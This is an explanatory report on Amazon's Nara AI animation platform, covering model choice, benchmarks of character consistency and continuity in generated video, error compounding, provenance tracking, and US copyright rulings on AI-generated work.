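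The main problem in running a finished model for artists is uneven demand, since hundreds of requests may arrive before a deadline and almost none overnight. CreativeFlux is supposed to add and remove GPUs as needed, and the advertisement lists "scaling a video generation endpoint to handle a production deadline" as a typical task. The engineer would also speed models up, for instance by quantization, which stores each weight with less precision. This saves memory and time but can slightly reduce picture quality.

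Several teams share CreativeFlux, so it needs quotas to stop one large training job from taking the GPUs that an artist needs that afternoon. A model update that improves the rabbit's fur could easily spoil her ears, so Amazon also wants automatic tests, with human reviewers where necessary, to catch a worse version of a model before it reaches artists.

CreativeFlux runs on two AWS services: EKS, which distributes software across many machines, and SageMaker, which helps engineers train models. The team behind CreativeFlux was still forming in the summer of 2026, when Amazon was looking for a "founding" manager. Amazon said productions were already running on Nara by then.

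### The case for and against using many models

A studio that relies on one model is in trouble if the supplier raises its price, falls behind or drops the product. Amazon itself provided an example in July. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*, reported that the company had stopped treating most of its general-purpose Nova models as a development priority, including the Reel video generator and the Canvas image generator. Existing customers still get support. MediaPost's *Amazon Phases Out Some AI Models, Advances Others* (2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that the company's AI products change with customers' needs. These models have no known link to Nara, but a production that depended on Reel would now have to plan a move to another model, which should be much easier on a platform that offers many.

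Replacing a model may still be slower than "model-agnostic" suggests. An adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so switching models requires training the rabbit's adapter again and having artists approve the results. A studio also usually can't attach its own adapter to a model that runs only on the supplier's servers, unless the supplier allows it. Yurtseven says studios like openly available models partly because studios can replace individual pieces and gain more control. Nara can therefore probably switch models most easily for generic shots, such as the flooded street, and least easily for the main characters.

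Models also differ in how they handle colour, texture and movement, so a shot of a street generated by one model and a close-up generated by another may not look as if they belong in the same scene. A compositor can correct the colours fairly easily, but movement is much harder to change. A production could avoid some of these mismatches by using only two or three models for its finished shots.

Licences also differ. VentureBeat mentions the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which allow commercial use, and others that forbid it. A model with a non-commercial licence may be fine for research but not for a series on Prime Video. fal reduces the work of checking licences by selling commercial access to the models it offers, though Amazon's lawyers would presumably still want to know what each supplier may do with uploaded pictures.

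The hardest problem to manage may be model changes outside Amazon's control. A supplier can update or withdraw a model between episode three and episode nine. The same prompt and reference picture may then produce a different rabbit, and a replacement shot for episode three may no longer match the shots around it. Redoing everything with the new model can be expensive. Yurtseven has seen workflows where changing one element and rerunning the whole chain costs about $1,000. Amazon can keep the same version of a model for a whole season if it built the model or has downloaded its weights. That is a good reason for Amazon to train its own models, even if outside ones make better-looking clips.

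## Which errors of AI video is it meant to fix?

In the press release that TV Technology reprinted, Amazon lists three problems that "no single model can address alone": character consistency, smooth motion between shots, and continuity across shots. Even with the best model for every shot, the shots may not fit together. Cheng also complains that models don't do what creators want.

Amazon had at least one of these problems in mind before the beta opened. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Plans to Use AI to Slash Film Production Times* mentioned character consistency across shots as a bottleneck that the new tools would address. The press release describes Nara as "solving" all three problems. TVBEurope's *AWS provides infrastructure for Amazon MGM Studios’ new AI animated projects* says Nara "aims to solve" them, which is closer to what Amazon has shown.

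### Characters that change between shots

After a cut, the rabbit's eyes might be closer together, her raincoat might have an extra pocket, or she might tower over a fox who was her height in the previous shot. *MSVBench* (2026), a standard set of tests for comparing models, scores these faults separately. An AI model estimates the ratio of two characters' heights, allowing for the camera angle, and the height score depends on how much that ratio varies. *MSVBench* uses separate recognition software for cartoon faces, fine-tuned on anime, presumably because software for human faces works poorly on drawn ones.

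The main cause is that a prompt leaves most details open. "A rabbit in a yellow raincoat" fits an enormous number of rabbits, and the model generates one of them. If c₁ and c₂ are the prompts for two shots, separate generation means:

x₁ ~ p(x | c₁) and x₂ ~ p(x | c₂)

Here p(x | c) is the probability that the model produces clip x from prompt c, and ~ means "drawn at random from". The two draws are independent, so the rabbits match only as closely as the prompts require. A longer description helps, but words can't specify the exact curve of an ear. New actions also need new prompts, and according to AWS's *Build character consistent storyboards using Amazon Nova in Amazon Bedrock*, even subtle changes to a prompt can produce dramatically different pictures.

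*MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 video systems on 300 scripts that specified the content, camera and timing of every shot. It scored 3,950 videos using specialised vision software and a model that answers questions about pictures. VideoGen-of-Thought, which generates its shots independently, had the second-best image quality but scored only 47 out of 100 for keeping characters and objects consistent. The other 13 systems scored between 82 and 95, counting only videos with at least two shots to compare.

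On a separate measure for faces, Seedance 2.0 came first with 78, and Kling 3.0 scored 59. All these systems were given only text, so a studio that also supplies pictures should get better results. The test also uses software designed for human faces, so it is weak evidence about cartoon characters such as a rabbit.

A reference picture removes much of the guesswork. The program divides it into tokens, like those of the clip, and the model compares the two sets. In a common design, it computes this for each token i in the clip:

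outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · vⱼ

vⱼ is the information in token j, which may come from the clip or from the reference, and the weights wᵢⱼ add up to 1. A token that covers the rabbit's left ear can give most of its weight to the ear in the reference picture, so the ear's shape and colour carry over. But a front view still leaves the back of her coat open, and the model may copy the picture's pose or lighting along with the rabbit. Character designers already draw "turnarounds", which show a character from several sides, and these should make good references.

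### Remembering the characters

Someone or something still has to choose the right reference for every shot. One solution is a memory that all the shots share.

*EntityBench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 140 scripts adapted from existing narrative video, with 2,491 shots in total. The longest scripts had 50 shots, and a character could disappear for as many as 48 shots before returning. With existing methods, consistency fell sharply as the gap between appearances grew.

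The team's own system, EntityMem, prepares its memory before it generates any video:

1. An image model draws several portraits of each character on a plain coloured background, and other software cuts out the figures.
2. One AI agent picks the best portrait and another checks it for mistakes. If the portrait fails, the system tries again.
3. For each place, the image model makes a panorama, which the system crops into left, centre and right views.
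4. Another agent arranges the portraits and places into one or more sample frames for each shot.
5. The video model receives the portraits, the sample frames and a text description.

The plain background separates the character from any one scene. A rabbit cut out of a night-time frame might still be lit blue in a scene set the next morning.

EntityMem builds on an earlier system, StoryMem, which stores whole frames in memory. EntityMem put characters in 96.7% of the shots where the script called for them, compared with 84.9% for StoryMem. It scored 0.74 out of 1 for drawing them as described, compared with StoryMem's 0.45.

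The score for showing recognisably the same character across shots rose from 0.23 to 0.41, a large improvement but still low. Characters that didn't match their descriptions scored zero. The two systems had almost the same cross-shot character scores when the team compared them episode by episode, so most of the gain probably came from drawing characters that matched their descriptions rather than from keeping them consistent across shots.

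EntityMem was slightly worse than StoryMem at keeping objects consistent, with a cross-shot accuracy of 0.16 compared with 0.20, so it might keep the rabbit's face but lose her umbrella. The team suspects that whole frames preserve props better when the props belong to a scene, and that the underlying model had not learned to combine separate pictures of objects.

Generating all the shots together doesn't solve the problem either. HoloCine and CineTrans both do this, and scored 0.23 and 0.09 respectively for showing the same character across shots. CineTrans had the best image quality of the four systems.

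StoryMem beat EntityMem when software measured only how similar a character's appearances were to one another. A system can do well on that test by drawing the character wrong in the same way every time. An agent in Nara that checks shots automatically would therefore need to compare each shot with the approved design as well as with the other shots.

*GroundShot* (2026) builds its memory from shots it has already generated, the opposite of EntityMem's approach. It first generates the shots most likely to be useful as references, whatever their order in the story. For example, it might generate a clear close-up of the rabbit before the opening view of her town, where she is only a few pixels tall. It checks each picture before adding it to the memory, and it works with existing video models without further training.

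References taken from finished shots already have the look of the film, but they can also carry its mistakes into later shots. EntityMem avoids this by preparing its references separately. Preparing them first seems safer for an animated series with approved designs, since the artists have drawn the rabbit before anyone generates a shot.

Fine-tuning stores a character in the model's weights instead. AWS did this with an image model for Mayu, the heroine of FuzzyPixel's short film *Picchu*.

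### Uneven motion

Amazon refers to "smooth motion between shots", while The Decoder refers to "choppy motion". These could be different faults. The rabbit might stutter or slide over the ground without pushing off within a single shot, or she might sprint in one shot and stroll in the next. Amazon hasn't specified which it means, and a studio would want to fix both.

Some errors come from limited clip length. If a generator makes four-second clips, a ten-second shot needs three of them. The usual way to join them is to give the model the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. The program keeps that frame fixed while the model removes noise from the other frames.

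A single frame shows where the rabbit is but not how fast she is moving. If she crosses the picture at 12 pixels a frame in the first clip, the model may start the second clip with her in exactly the right place but move her at 8 pixels a frame, so she suddenly appears to slow down. Supplying the last several frames helps, because the change in her position from one frame to the next shows her speed.

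An artist can also set the last frame, so that the rabbit lands where the storyboard puts her. In a 96-frame shot, the model still has to generate the 94 frames in between. The rabbit might clear the puddle in 10 frames or hang in the air for 30, which would ruin the timing of a joke.

Copying frames forward can also let small mistakes in colour or shape build up, because every clip starts from a picture that the model generated. EntityMem limits this by reusing the last frame only when the action continues directly from the previous shot. It also keeps that frame out of the memory, so the frame can't replace the checked portraits.

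When the film cuts to a new camera angle, the last frame of one shot is no use as the starting picture for the next. A 3D scene works much better, because the animator creates the rabbit's run as one continuous motion in Maya and places two cameras. Frame 48 comes from the first camera and frame 49 from the second, so the rabbit's legs are in the right position on both sides of the cut.

Research scores for smoothness often cover only motion within a shot, so a high score does not mean that the shots cut together well. In *EntityBench*, CineTrans had the smoothest motion within shots, at 0.99 out of 1, but it scored only 0.51 for visual continuity at cuts within a scene, compared with 0.74 for EntityMem.

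### Breaks in continuity

From one shot to the next, a puddle might move to the other side of the street, evening might turn into noon, or a rabbit's lost boot might reappear on her foot. On a live-action set, a script supervisor takes notes and photographs to prevent such errors.

An ordinary video model has no lasting record of the scene beyond the pixels of the clip. If one shot shows a street and the next shows the houses that were behind the camera, the model has to generate those houses from scratch, and they may look different each time.

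Some details of a character's appearance are supposed to change, so a record of appearances isn't enough. If the rabbit loses a boot in shot 12, she needs to be without it in shot 13, even though her approved portrait shows two. *PersonaShot* (2026) tests for this by assessing a character's state within each shot, how it changes across each cut, and how it develops over the whole sequence. Nara already needs a database to track shots. If the database also recorded "left boot missing from shot 12 onward", an agent could add that detail to later prompts and choose a reference picture without the boot. Amazon hasn't said that Nara does this.

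The best remedy for places is probably a guide image from a 3D scene, such as a depth map, in which each pixel records the distance to the nearest surface. The model receives the map along with the noisy clip at every step, so the scene's geometry is already set and the model only has to fill in the appearance. A pose guide does the same for a character, usually with a simple skeleton that shows the position of each joint.

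Depth matters most when the camera moves. If the camera moves sideways by a distance d, an object at distance Z shifts across the picture by:

shift = f · d / Z

f is the focal length of the lens, measured in pixels. With f at 1,000 and a movement of 20 centimetres, a rabbit two metres away shifts by 100 pixels and a house 20 metres away by only 10. A 3D program calculates this exactly for every object. A model with only a text prompt has to estimate it, and if it gets the ratio wrong, the house seems to slide along behind the rabbit.

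The same depth map fits a brick wall and a plaster one, so the model still needs a reference picture for colours and surfaces. *MSBench* and *EntityBench* didn't test depth or pose guides, so their scores don't measure how much the guides would help. The best evidence from Amazon is *Flicker*, where 3D guides alone didn't stop the characters drifting from their designs.

### Repairing part of a shot

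Sometimes a shot is good except for one detail, such as a character's boot. Generating the shot again might fix the boot but spoil a jump that was already right. Inpainting avoids this by changing only a chosen area.

The artist makes a mask, m, which is 1 where the picture should change and 0 everywhere else. The model then generates the clip in the usual way, but after each step the program restores the original outside the mask:

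xₜ₋₁ = m · (new version) + (1 − m) · (original clip with noise added)

Both versions have the same amount of noise, so they blend, and the model can match the new boot to the leg and street around it. At the end, a compositor can put the original pixels back outside the mask, which guarantees that the rest of the shot is unchanged.

The mask has to follow the boot through all 96 frames. It should also cover the boot's shadow and its reflection in the puddle, or the viewer will see a bare foot with the reflection of a boot. If a detail appears in only a few frames, it may be quicker for an artist to paint the correction by hand.

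### Models that don't follow direction

AI video systems often fail to follow camera instructions. A director might ask for a tilted camera that follows a rabbit down the street and get a level view from a fixed position. In *MSBench*, even the best system, Seedance 2.0, scored only 58 out of 100 for camera control, with Kling 3.0 just behind.

The systems handled ordinary camera requests much better than unusual ones. Shots from the 14 systems scored 76 for an eye-level view and 74 for a still camera, but only 27 for a camera that travels with its subject and 14 for a tilted angle. When a system missed the request, it usually produced a still camera, a wider view or an eye-level one. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of some camera directions and recommend adding more labelled examples of them to the training data.

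Some AI video models also fail to cut between shots. Four older models in the test often turned a script of several shots into a single take. Developers usually split training footage at every cut, so these models' training data contained few cuts. Six of the 14 systems were also 13 to 47 percentage points less likely to cut when the next shot stayed in the same place than when it moved to a new one. That would be a serious handicap in a kitchen conversation, which may cut between two faces 20 times. Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0 had no significant gap, so developers can train models to avoid this fault.

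A newer video model can improve at one skill and get worse at another. Between Kling 2.6 and Kling 3.0, the share of videos with the right number of shots rose by 67 percentage points. But the share of gradual transitions (such as a dissolve, where one picture fades into the next) that came out as requested fell from 17.5% to 3.6%.

These failures aren't equally important to a studio. An editor can make a dissolve in Premiere Pro in seconds, and can put the cuts in the right places if each shot is a separate clip. A wrong camera angle is much harder to correct afterwards. The 3D scene helps here too, since an artist can set the camera in Maya and send the model a depth map of that view.

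Making each shot as a separate clip gives the director full control over the cuts, but the model can no longer compare the shots with one another, so the production has to keep the characters and places consistent by other means.

Attractive demonstration clips are a poor guide to whether a system avoids these errors. The 14 systems' rankings for aesthetic quality and for overall performance had a correlation of only 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The overall ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with people's choices between pairs of videos.

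### Which remedies Nara could use

Nara's connections to artists' existing programs would make all of these remedies practical. Amazon has confirmed much less.

| Remedy | What the connections would allow | What Amazon has stated |
|---|---|---|
| Reference pictures | Send a painting from Photoshop or a render from Maya to a video model | The *Flicker* team fine-tuned models on its concept art; no details for Nara |
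| Fixed first and last frames | Render both frames from the 3D scene | No details |
| Depth or pose guides | Export them from Maya, Blender or Unreal | The *Flicker* team guided models with 3D assets and rigs, but Amazon's account doesn't name Nara |
| Memory across shots | Let agents attach approved pictures and notes to each request | Agents "carry full creative context across titles", with no explanation of what that includes |
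| Repair of part of a shot | Make a mask in Nuke or After Effects | Users can "make edits"; a job advertisement mentions altering existing video |

Amazon's claim about creative context "across titles" is the closest it comes to describing a shared memory. The phrase is surprising because most continuity errors happen within one episode, but Amazon may have franchises in mind, where a character appears in several series. Context could also mean text, such as the script and the director's notes, which would help an agent plan but wouldn't give a video model the exact shape of a character's ear.

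### How small error rates add up

Suppose each shot has a 95% chance of showing the rabbit correctly, and that the result of one shot doesn't affect any other. The chance that n shots are all correct is:

P(all correct) = 0.95ⁿ

The chance that every shot is right is about 36% for 20 shots and about 0.02%, or one in 4,700, for an 11-minute episode with 165 four-second shots. A studio that kept regenerating the whole episode until every shot was right would have to generate about 780,000 shots on average.

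Checking the shots one by one and redoing only the bad ones is far cheaper. Each shot then takes 1 / 0.95 attempts on average, so the episode takes:

165 / 0.95 ≈ 174 generations

That is only nine more than the number of shots, but it depends on someone catching every mistake. If a reviewer misses one bad shot in ten, about 0.5% of the approved shots are wrong. Episodes then average 0.9 errors each, and only about 42% have none. Cheng told Masunaga that "people are still responsible for the output", so the final check presumably falls to an artist or supervisor. Software could help by pointing out likely errors, as long as the reviewer doesn't trust it too much.

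The 95% figure is also optimistic, because the set, the movement and the camera have to be right as well as the rabbit. If each of the four independently has a 95% chance of being right, only 81% of attempts succeed and the episode needs about 203 attempts. At David Bianchi's rough rate of 22 renders for every four seconds, it would need around 3,600.

In practice, shots don't fail independently, because they often share a cause of failure, such as a bad reference picture. Suppose the reference is wrong in 5% of productions and every shot copies it faithfully. Each shot still has a 95% chance of being correct, but now so does the whole episode. When the reference is wrong, all 165 shots are wrong, and redoing them is pointless until someone replaces the picture. This is why a character's first clear appearance matters so much. *GroundShot* argues that viewers compare each later appearance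 with that one, so its quality limits everything that follows.

Errors can also build up if each shot takes its reference from the previous one. An ear that is slightly too long in shot 5 may be even longer by shot 30, so the chance that a shot is correct falls during the episode instead of staying at 95%. Using the original approved design as the reference for every shot prevents most of this.

Some shots are also much harder than others. If 150 of the shots succeed 99% of the time and the other 15 only 55% of the time, the average is still 95%. The total rises only slightly, to about 179 generations, but the 15 hard shots need 27 of them. If the model can't produce a shot at all, an artist has to animate it or the director has to change it.

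Finally, each shot has to match the ones before and after it. A new version of shot 40 might correct the rabbit's coat but leave her on the wrong side of the street for shot 41. The reviewer then has to check both cuts again, and one correction can lead to several more.

### What the released images show

In its launch announcement, Amazon gave no failure rates and didn't compare Nara with a stand-alone generator. In a job advertisement for a programme manager, it requires "production-grade quality" before a new feature reaches creative partners, but doesn't define that standard. It also describes changing the order of work after "a model evaluation result".

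The public first saw images from the three series at AI on the Lot, according to Malay Mail's *Amazon MGM backs AI-created kids' series* (2026). The reaction was hostile, but the critics' main complaints weren't about the errors on Amazon's list.

In responses collected by Creative Bloq (2026), people called *Love, Diana Music Hunters* a "bootleg" of Netflix's *KPop Demon Hunters* or simply "slop". Kotaku (2026) also said it "looks awfully familiar". Loryn Brantz, who created an earlier cupcake character for BuzzFeed, believes *Cupcake & Friends* is based on her design and called the result a "soulless AI puppet". Cartoon Brew reports that many critics of Jorge R. Gutierrez's involvement objected to the threat to animation jobs and the use of artists' protected work.

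These criticisms are about originality, ethics and taste. They affect whether people will want to watch the programmes, but they don't help much in assessing Nara's technology. None of the critics identifies a face that changed after a cut or a puddle that moved. Still images can't show uneven motion, and a few pictures are too few to show whether a character stays consistent for an episode.

The style of *Punky Duck* would have made motion harder to judge even with more footage. Masunaga describes the series as "stop-motion-style". Stop-motion animators move a puppet slightly between photographs, and a little jerkiness is part of the charm. A viewer might not be able to tell an intended jerk from a model's mistake.

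Cheng is more positive about the technology. He says the industry is moving beyond the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at an almost human face (Hayes, *Amazon MGM Studios VP Albert Cheng*). A cupcake and a duck are easy cases by that standard, and live action with generated people would be a much harder test.

His answer to creators who find AI uncooperative was that Amazon is "turning those models into usable tools for the industry", as The Decoder quotes him. This is plausible, since EntityMem improved on StoryMem without additional training. Nara could improve on the models it uses in the same way, and its links to 3D programs could provide camera control that text prompts don't. But EntityMem still often failed to keep characters and props consistent. Amazon could show how far Nara has got by publishing, for one complete episode, how many attempts each finished shot took and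 how many shots artists had to correct by hand.

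## How does it record who made what, and why does that matter for copyright?

Nara is meant to record where every element came from, so Amazon should be able to count failed attempts and manual corrections. TVBEurope reports that the companies list this record-keeping as "complete provenance tracking for IP protection". "IP protection" could mean proving that Amazon owns a picture, or showing that the picture doesn't copy someone else's. Amazon hasn't said which it means or what the record contains.

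Creative Tech Orbit reports that at the launch, Albert Cheng described tracking human input as a way to ensure that content is copyrightable and monetizable. Revenue depends on copyright because a studio makes money by selling rights to show, copy and adapt its work. If nobody owns the copyright in a picture of a cartoon rabbit, anyone can print it on a lunchbox without paying the studio.

A studio normally owns its employees' drawings as "works made for hire". The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) explains that an AI system can't produce a work made for hire because it isn't an author. If a model did all the creative work, the studio has no copyright to acquire.

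Buyers therefore have a reason to ask how a programme was made. They already check the "chain of title", the documents that trace ownership from the original writer or artist to the seller. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns in its guide *Generative AI and the Future of Authorship* (2025) that undisclosed AI material can lower a property's value, and expects these checks to include the role of AI.

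### What the record could contain

A useful record would list, for every version of every asset, the earlier versions it came from, the person or model that made it, and what they did. Here is an invented example for the four-second shot of the rabbit jumping over a puddle.

| Entry | Asset | Made from | Made by | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Painting of the rabbit | Nothing earlier | Character artist, in Photoshop | Layered file, date, artist's contract |
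| 2 | 3D rabbit | 1 | Modeller, in Maya | Model and rig |
| 3 | Animated preview, 96 frames | 2 | Animator, in Maya | Poses, timing, camera path |
| 4 | Generated clip, version 1 | 1 and 3 | Outside video model, run by an agent | Model version, prompt written by the agent, settings; artist rejected it because an ear was too long |
| 5 | Generated clip, version 2 | 1 and 3 | Same model, run by an artist | Prompt written by the artist; artist chose this version |
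| 6 | Finished shot | 5 | Compositor, in Nuke | Splash repainted by hand; boot repaired in frames 40 to 61 |
| 7 | Approval | 6 | Effects supervisor | Name, date, comments |

The links are the most useful part. If the supplier of the video model lost a lawsuit, Amazon could find every finished shot that used the model. If the painting in entry 1 turned out to be a copy, Amazon could find everything made from it.

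Software would have to create most of these entries, because one episode could take thousands of generations and no artist will write up that many by hand. Nara's connections to Maya and Nuke could help log the work, but anything done elsewhere, such as a sketch on paper, would be missing from the record unless someone added it.

The system could also make later tampering easy to detect. A standard method is to calculate a hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel of a file changes. Each entry n gets a hash that also covers the entries it came from:

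hₙ = H(fileₙ, detailsₙ, hashes of its sources)

H is the function that calculates the hash. If someone replaced the painting in entry 1, its new hash would no longer match the one used in entries 2, 4 and 5. But hashes can't show whether an entry was true when it was logged. If an artist traced a picture from the internet and logged it as original, the hashes would still match.

### Content credentials

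Amazon already attaches a simpler kind of record, called Content Credentials, to some AI pictures. It is tamper-resistant data attached to a file that shows how and when someone created or changed it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and the BBC, sets the standard. Amazon joined its steering committee in September 2024, according to C2PA.

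That month, Amazon began adding credentials to pictures from its Titan image generator. The credentials record the model, the platform and the type of task, according to AWS's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024). Amazon added them to its video generator's output in June 2025, according to AWS News' *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Nova Reel 1.1* (2025).

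Credentials like these wouldn't do much to support a copyright claim, because they establish that a model made the clip, while the studio needs evidence of what people contributed. The C2PA standard can also describe edits, so a fuller credential could include the compositor's work. A shared format would suit a platform that connects programs from several companies. *The Paper Trail* (Bulger, Gonzalez Thomas and colleagues, 2025), a panel discussion on attribution and copyright, emphasizes making the many existing tracking technologies work together.

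Amazon hasn't said that Nara uses C2PA. It could keep a detailed private record for its lawyers and attach a short credential to the finished programme, since few studios would want to publish their prompts and artists' notes.

### The rule on human authorship

US copyright protects original expression by a human author, and it begins automatically when the author records the work. Owners of US works generally must register before they can sue for infringement. Under guidance from 2023, applicants must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and briefly describe the human contribution. By January 2025 the Copyright Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material, but each registration covered only the human part.

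In its January 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give people enough control over the result. To illustrate, its staff asked an image generator for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt was long, but it didn't mention the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the system filled those in. It also gave the cat a human hand. When the staff ran the same prompt again, they got a very different cat.

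In the Copyright Office's view, rewriting a prompt many times doesn't give someone authorship of the output, because copyright protects authorship, not effort, and each attempt still leaves the result to chance. Choosing the best result isn't authorship either. By that standard, an artist who picks the best of several generated rabbits has no copyright claim to it.

Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag disagree, and told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make its writer the author. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, warned against a permanent rule because prompts could become much more detailed. The Office accepted that better control might change its conclusion, but said that more automation might strengthen it.

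The artist contributes less to a Nara project if an AI agent writes the prompt, picks the reference pictures and rejects the bad clips. In the Office's analysis, a system that turns a prompt into a picture determines most of the expression. Cheng told Masunaga that AI "can't make decisions", but the Office's analysis applies whether or not one calls this deciding. A record can document human authorship only if there was some, so entries 4 and 5 need to distinguish the agent's prompt from the artist's.

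The Office's report is guidance, and courts have the final word. In Thaler v. Perlmutter, computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that he said his "Creativity Machine" had made on its own. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Office's refusal in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

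The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the appeal doesn't set a precedent. Knobbe Martens' analysis, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, therefore goes a little too far in saying that the refusal essentially applies the rule nationwide. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question in another case. In practice, though, studios across the country face the same rule when they register works, because they all use the same Copyright Office.

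Thaler's case is also a poor test for a film, because the courts didn't have to determine how much human input copyright requires. Thaler named the machine as the author and, as Knobbe Martens explains, gave up the argument that he was the author himself.

Allen v. Perlmutter, in a federal court in Colorado, is much closer to a studio's situation. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a prize at a state fair, and he compares the tool to a camera, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. In August 2025, he asked the court to rule in his favour. The Copyright Office asked for the opposite in its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a ruling.

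### How the rule applies to three shots

If an artist types "a flooded street at dusk, seen from above" and uses the resulting clip unchanged, Amazon has no copyright in that clip under the Copyright Office's rule, and a competitor could probably reuse it. The episode as a whole is still protected. The Office gives a nearly identical example of a film with AI-generated effects or backgrounds, which can have copyright even if those elements can't on their own.

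So using prompts to make a few backgrounds is a small commercial risk, but using them to make a main character is a much bigger one, because toys, sequels and spin-offs depend on owning the character.

A shot generated from an artist's drawings has better protection. The Copyright Office's example is *Rose Enigma*. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses and had a model turn the drawing into a realistic picture. The outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems and leaves were still visible in it. The Office registered the work, but only for the human drawing that was "clearly perceptible" in the result. Kashtanova didn't claim the realistic nose and lips or the lighting.

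The Office refused to register another picture, *Suryast*, which a model had made by applying the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to the applicant's photograph. It refused because the photograph was no longer clear enough in the result.

For the rabbit, copyright should cover the shape of her ears and the design of her coat if they carry over from the painting. It probably also covers the poses and timing from the Maya preview, although *Rose Enigma* and *Suryast* are both still pictures. It wouldn't cover fur or reflections that the model added. Keeping the character consistent therefore has legal as well as visual value, because less of the artist's work is left to protect if the model drifts from the approved design.

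Fine-tuning makes this harder to judge. The artist's drawings affect the model's weights, but the person generating the shot may not supply a drawing. A well-trained model could still reproduce the rabbit clearly enough for the drawings to be perceptible, but in both of the Office's examples, someone supplied a picture directly.

When an editor heavily reworks a generated clip by hand, copyright covers the editor's additions but not the generated clip. The changes must also be original, which takes a small amount of creativity. Repainting the splash as a crown of droplets is probably creative enough, but removing a third ear probably isn't. The Nuke file would be good evidence because it keeps the compositor's additions separate from the generated clip.

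Work edited with inpainting may qualify for copyright, depending on the particular edits. The Copyright Office discusses Midjourney's version and says that such tools, unlike a prompt alone, can let people control where individual elements go.

Copyright can also protect the order of the shots. In an earlier decision about the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office accepted copyright in the author's text and arrangement of the pages but not in the individual Midjourney images. Arranging only two or three elements usually isn't enough, but an editor who selects and orders 165 shots should easily qualify.

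### What the record can't settle

Even a complete record covers only what happens after someone adds the first file. If two people disagree about who created a character years earlier, as in the dispute over BuzzFeed's cupcake, they need old contracts and drawings.

A record is more useful when a finished picture resembles someone else's work, because copyright forbids copying but allows two artists to make similar pictures independently. Nik Kleverov, co-founder of the production company Native Foreign, says in Screen Daily's *AI On The Lot* that the company logs every prompt to make sure none refers to an established title.

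Such a log is only partial evidence that a work was created independently. The model may have trained on an older work and reproduced part of it in response to an innocent prompt. The artist might never have seen the older work, but not knowing about it is generally no defence to infringement.

The log can also help a copyright owner who accuses a Nara production of infringement. In Alcon v. Tesla, the producer of *Blade Runner 2049* accuses Tesla of using AI to imitate an image from the film. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026), the court didn't judge infringement by the end product alone, and it left fair use for a later stage. If an artist on Nara used a still from another studio's film as a reference, the log would preserve evidence of that even if the finished shot looked quite different.

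The record also cannot establish that an outside model's developer trained it lawfully. It can include the model's name and version, but Amazon may not know which films or pictures the supplier used. *Content ARCs* (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2025) proposes linking provenance standards to licences and to methods for estimating which training works influenced an output. That would help, but it is a research proposal and would need the cooperation of the companies that train the models.

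### The lawsuits over training data

Developers usually defend training on copyrighted work as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the developer copied and the effect on the original's market. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2025 that training a language model on purchased books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, and a video model that can reproduce a studio's characters may harm the studio's market more than a language model harms the market for books.

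Hollywood's lawsuits against Midjourney address that situation more directly. Disney and Universal sued in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. *Midjourney* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Disney and Universal allege the company's models generate characters such as Bart Simpson and Darth Vader, while Midjourney argues that fair use covers its training.

The studios and Midjourney are still exchanging evidence. On 29 September 2026, a magistrate judge approved an agreed procedure for Midjourney to copy all the image and video data used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). Midjourney has also tried to narrow the case, citing a March Supreme Court decision that limited internet providers' liability for their customers'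 infringement. The studios oppose this, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. There is no sign yet of a fair use ruling.

Part of the dispute between Midjourney and the studios suing it concerns tools like Nara, though Amazon isn't one of those studios. In June the magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The order covers AI use that leads to pictures and videos for consumers, according to Сизов. Midjourney also wants it to cover internal uses, such as storyboarding. It argues that if studios train their own models on unlicensed work, that would be evidence the practice is normal in the industry. The studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, called the search for these documents a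 "fishing expedition".

Midjourney also wants every prompt the studios entered into its service, and the results. If Amazon ever brought a similar case, the defendant would probably ask for Nara's records too.

Smaller copyright owners are suing too. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports that the photography company Evox accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its car photographs without permission. The case concerns image generators, but Runway also makes video models for film studios, so a studio's supplier can face claims from copyright owners outside the film business.

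### Training on owned material

The simplest way for Amazon to reduce this risk is to train on its own films and artwork. A studio can't infringe a copyright it owns, and it can document where the material came from. The benefit doesn't extend to the outside models that Nara also uses.

Amazon probably made its in-house models by fine-tuning existing ones. If so, the original developers' training data still affects the results, which may be a problem. If the original model learned how water moves from a disputed film, fine-tuning it on clean pictures of the rabbit doesn't remove that film from its training data.

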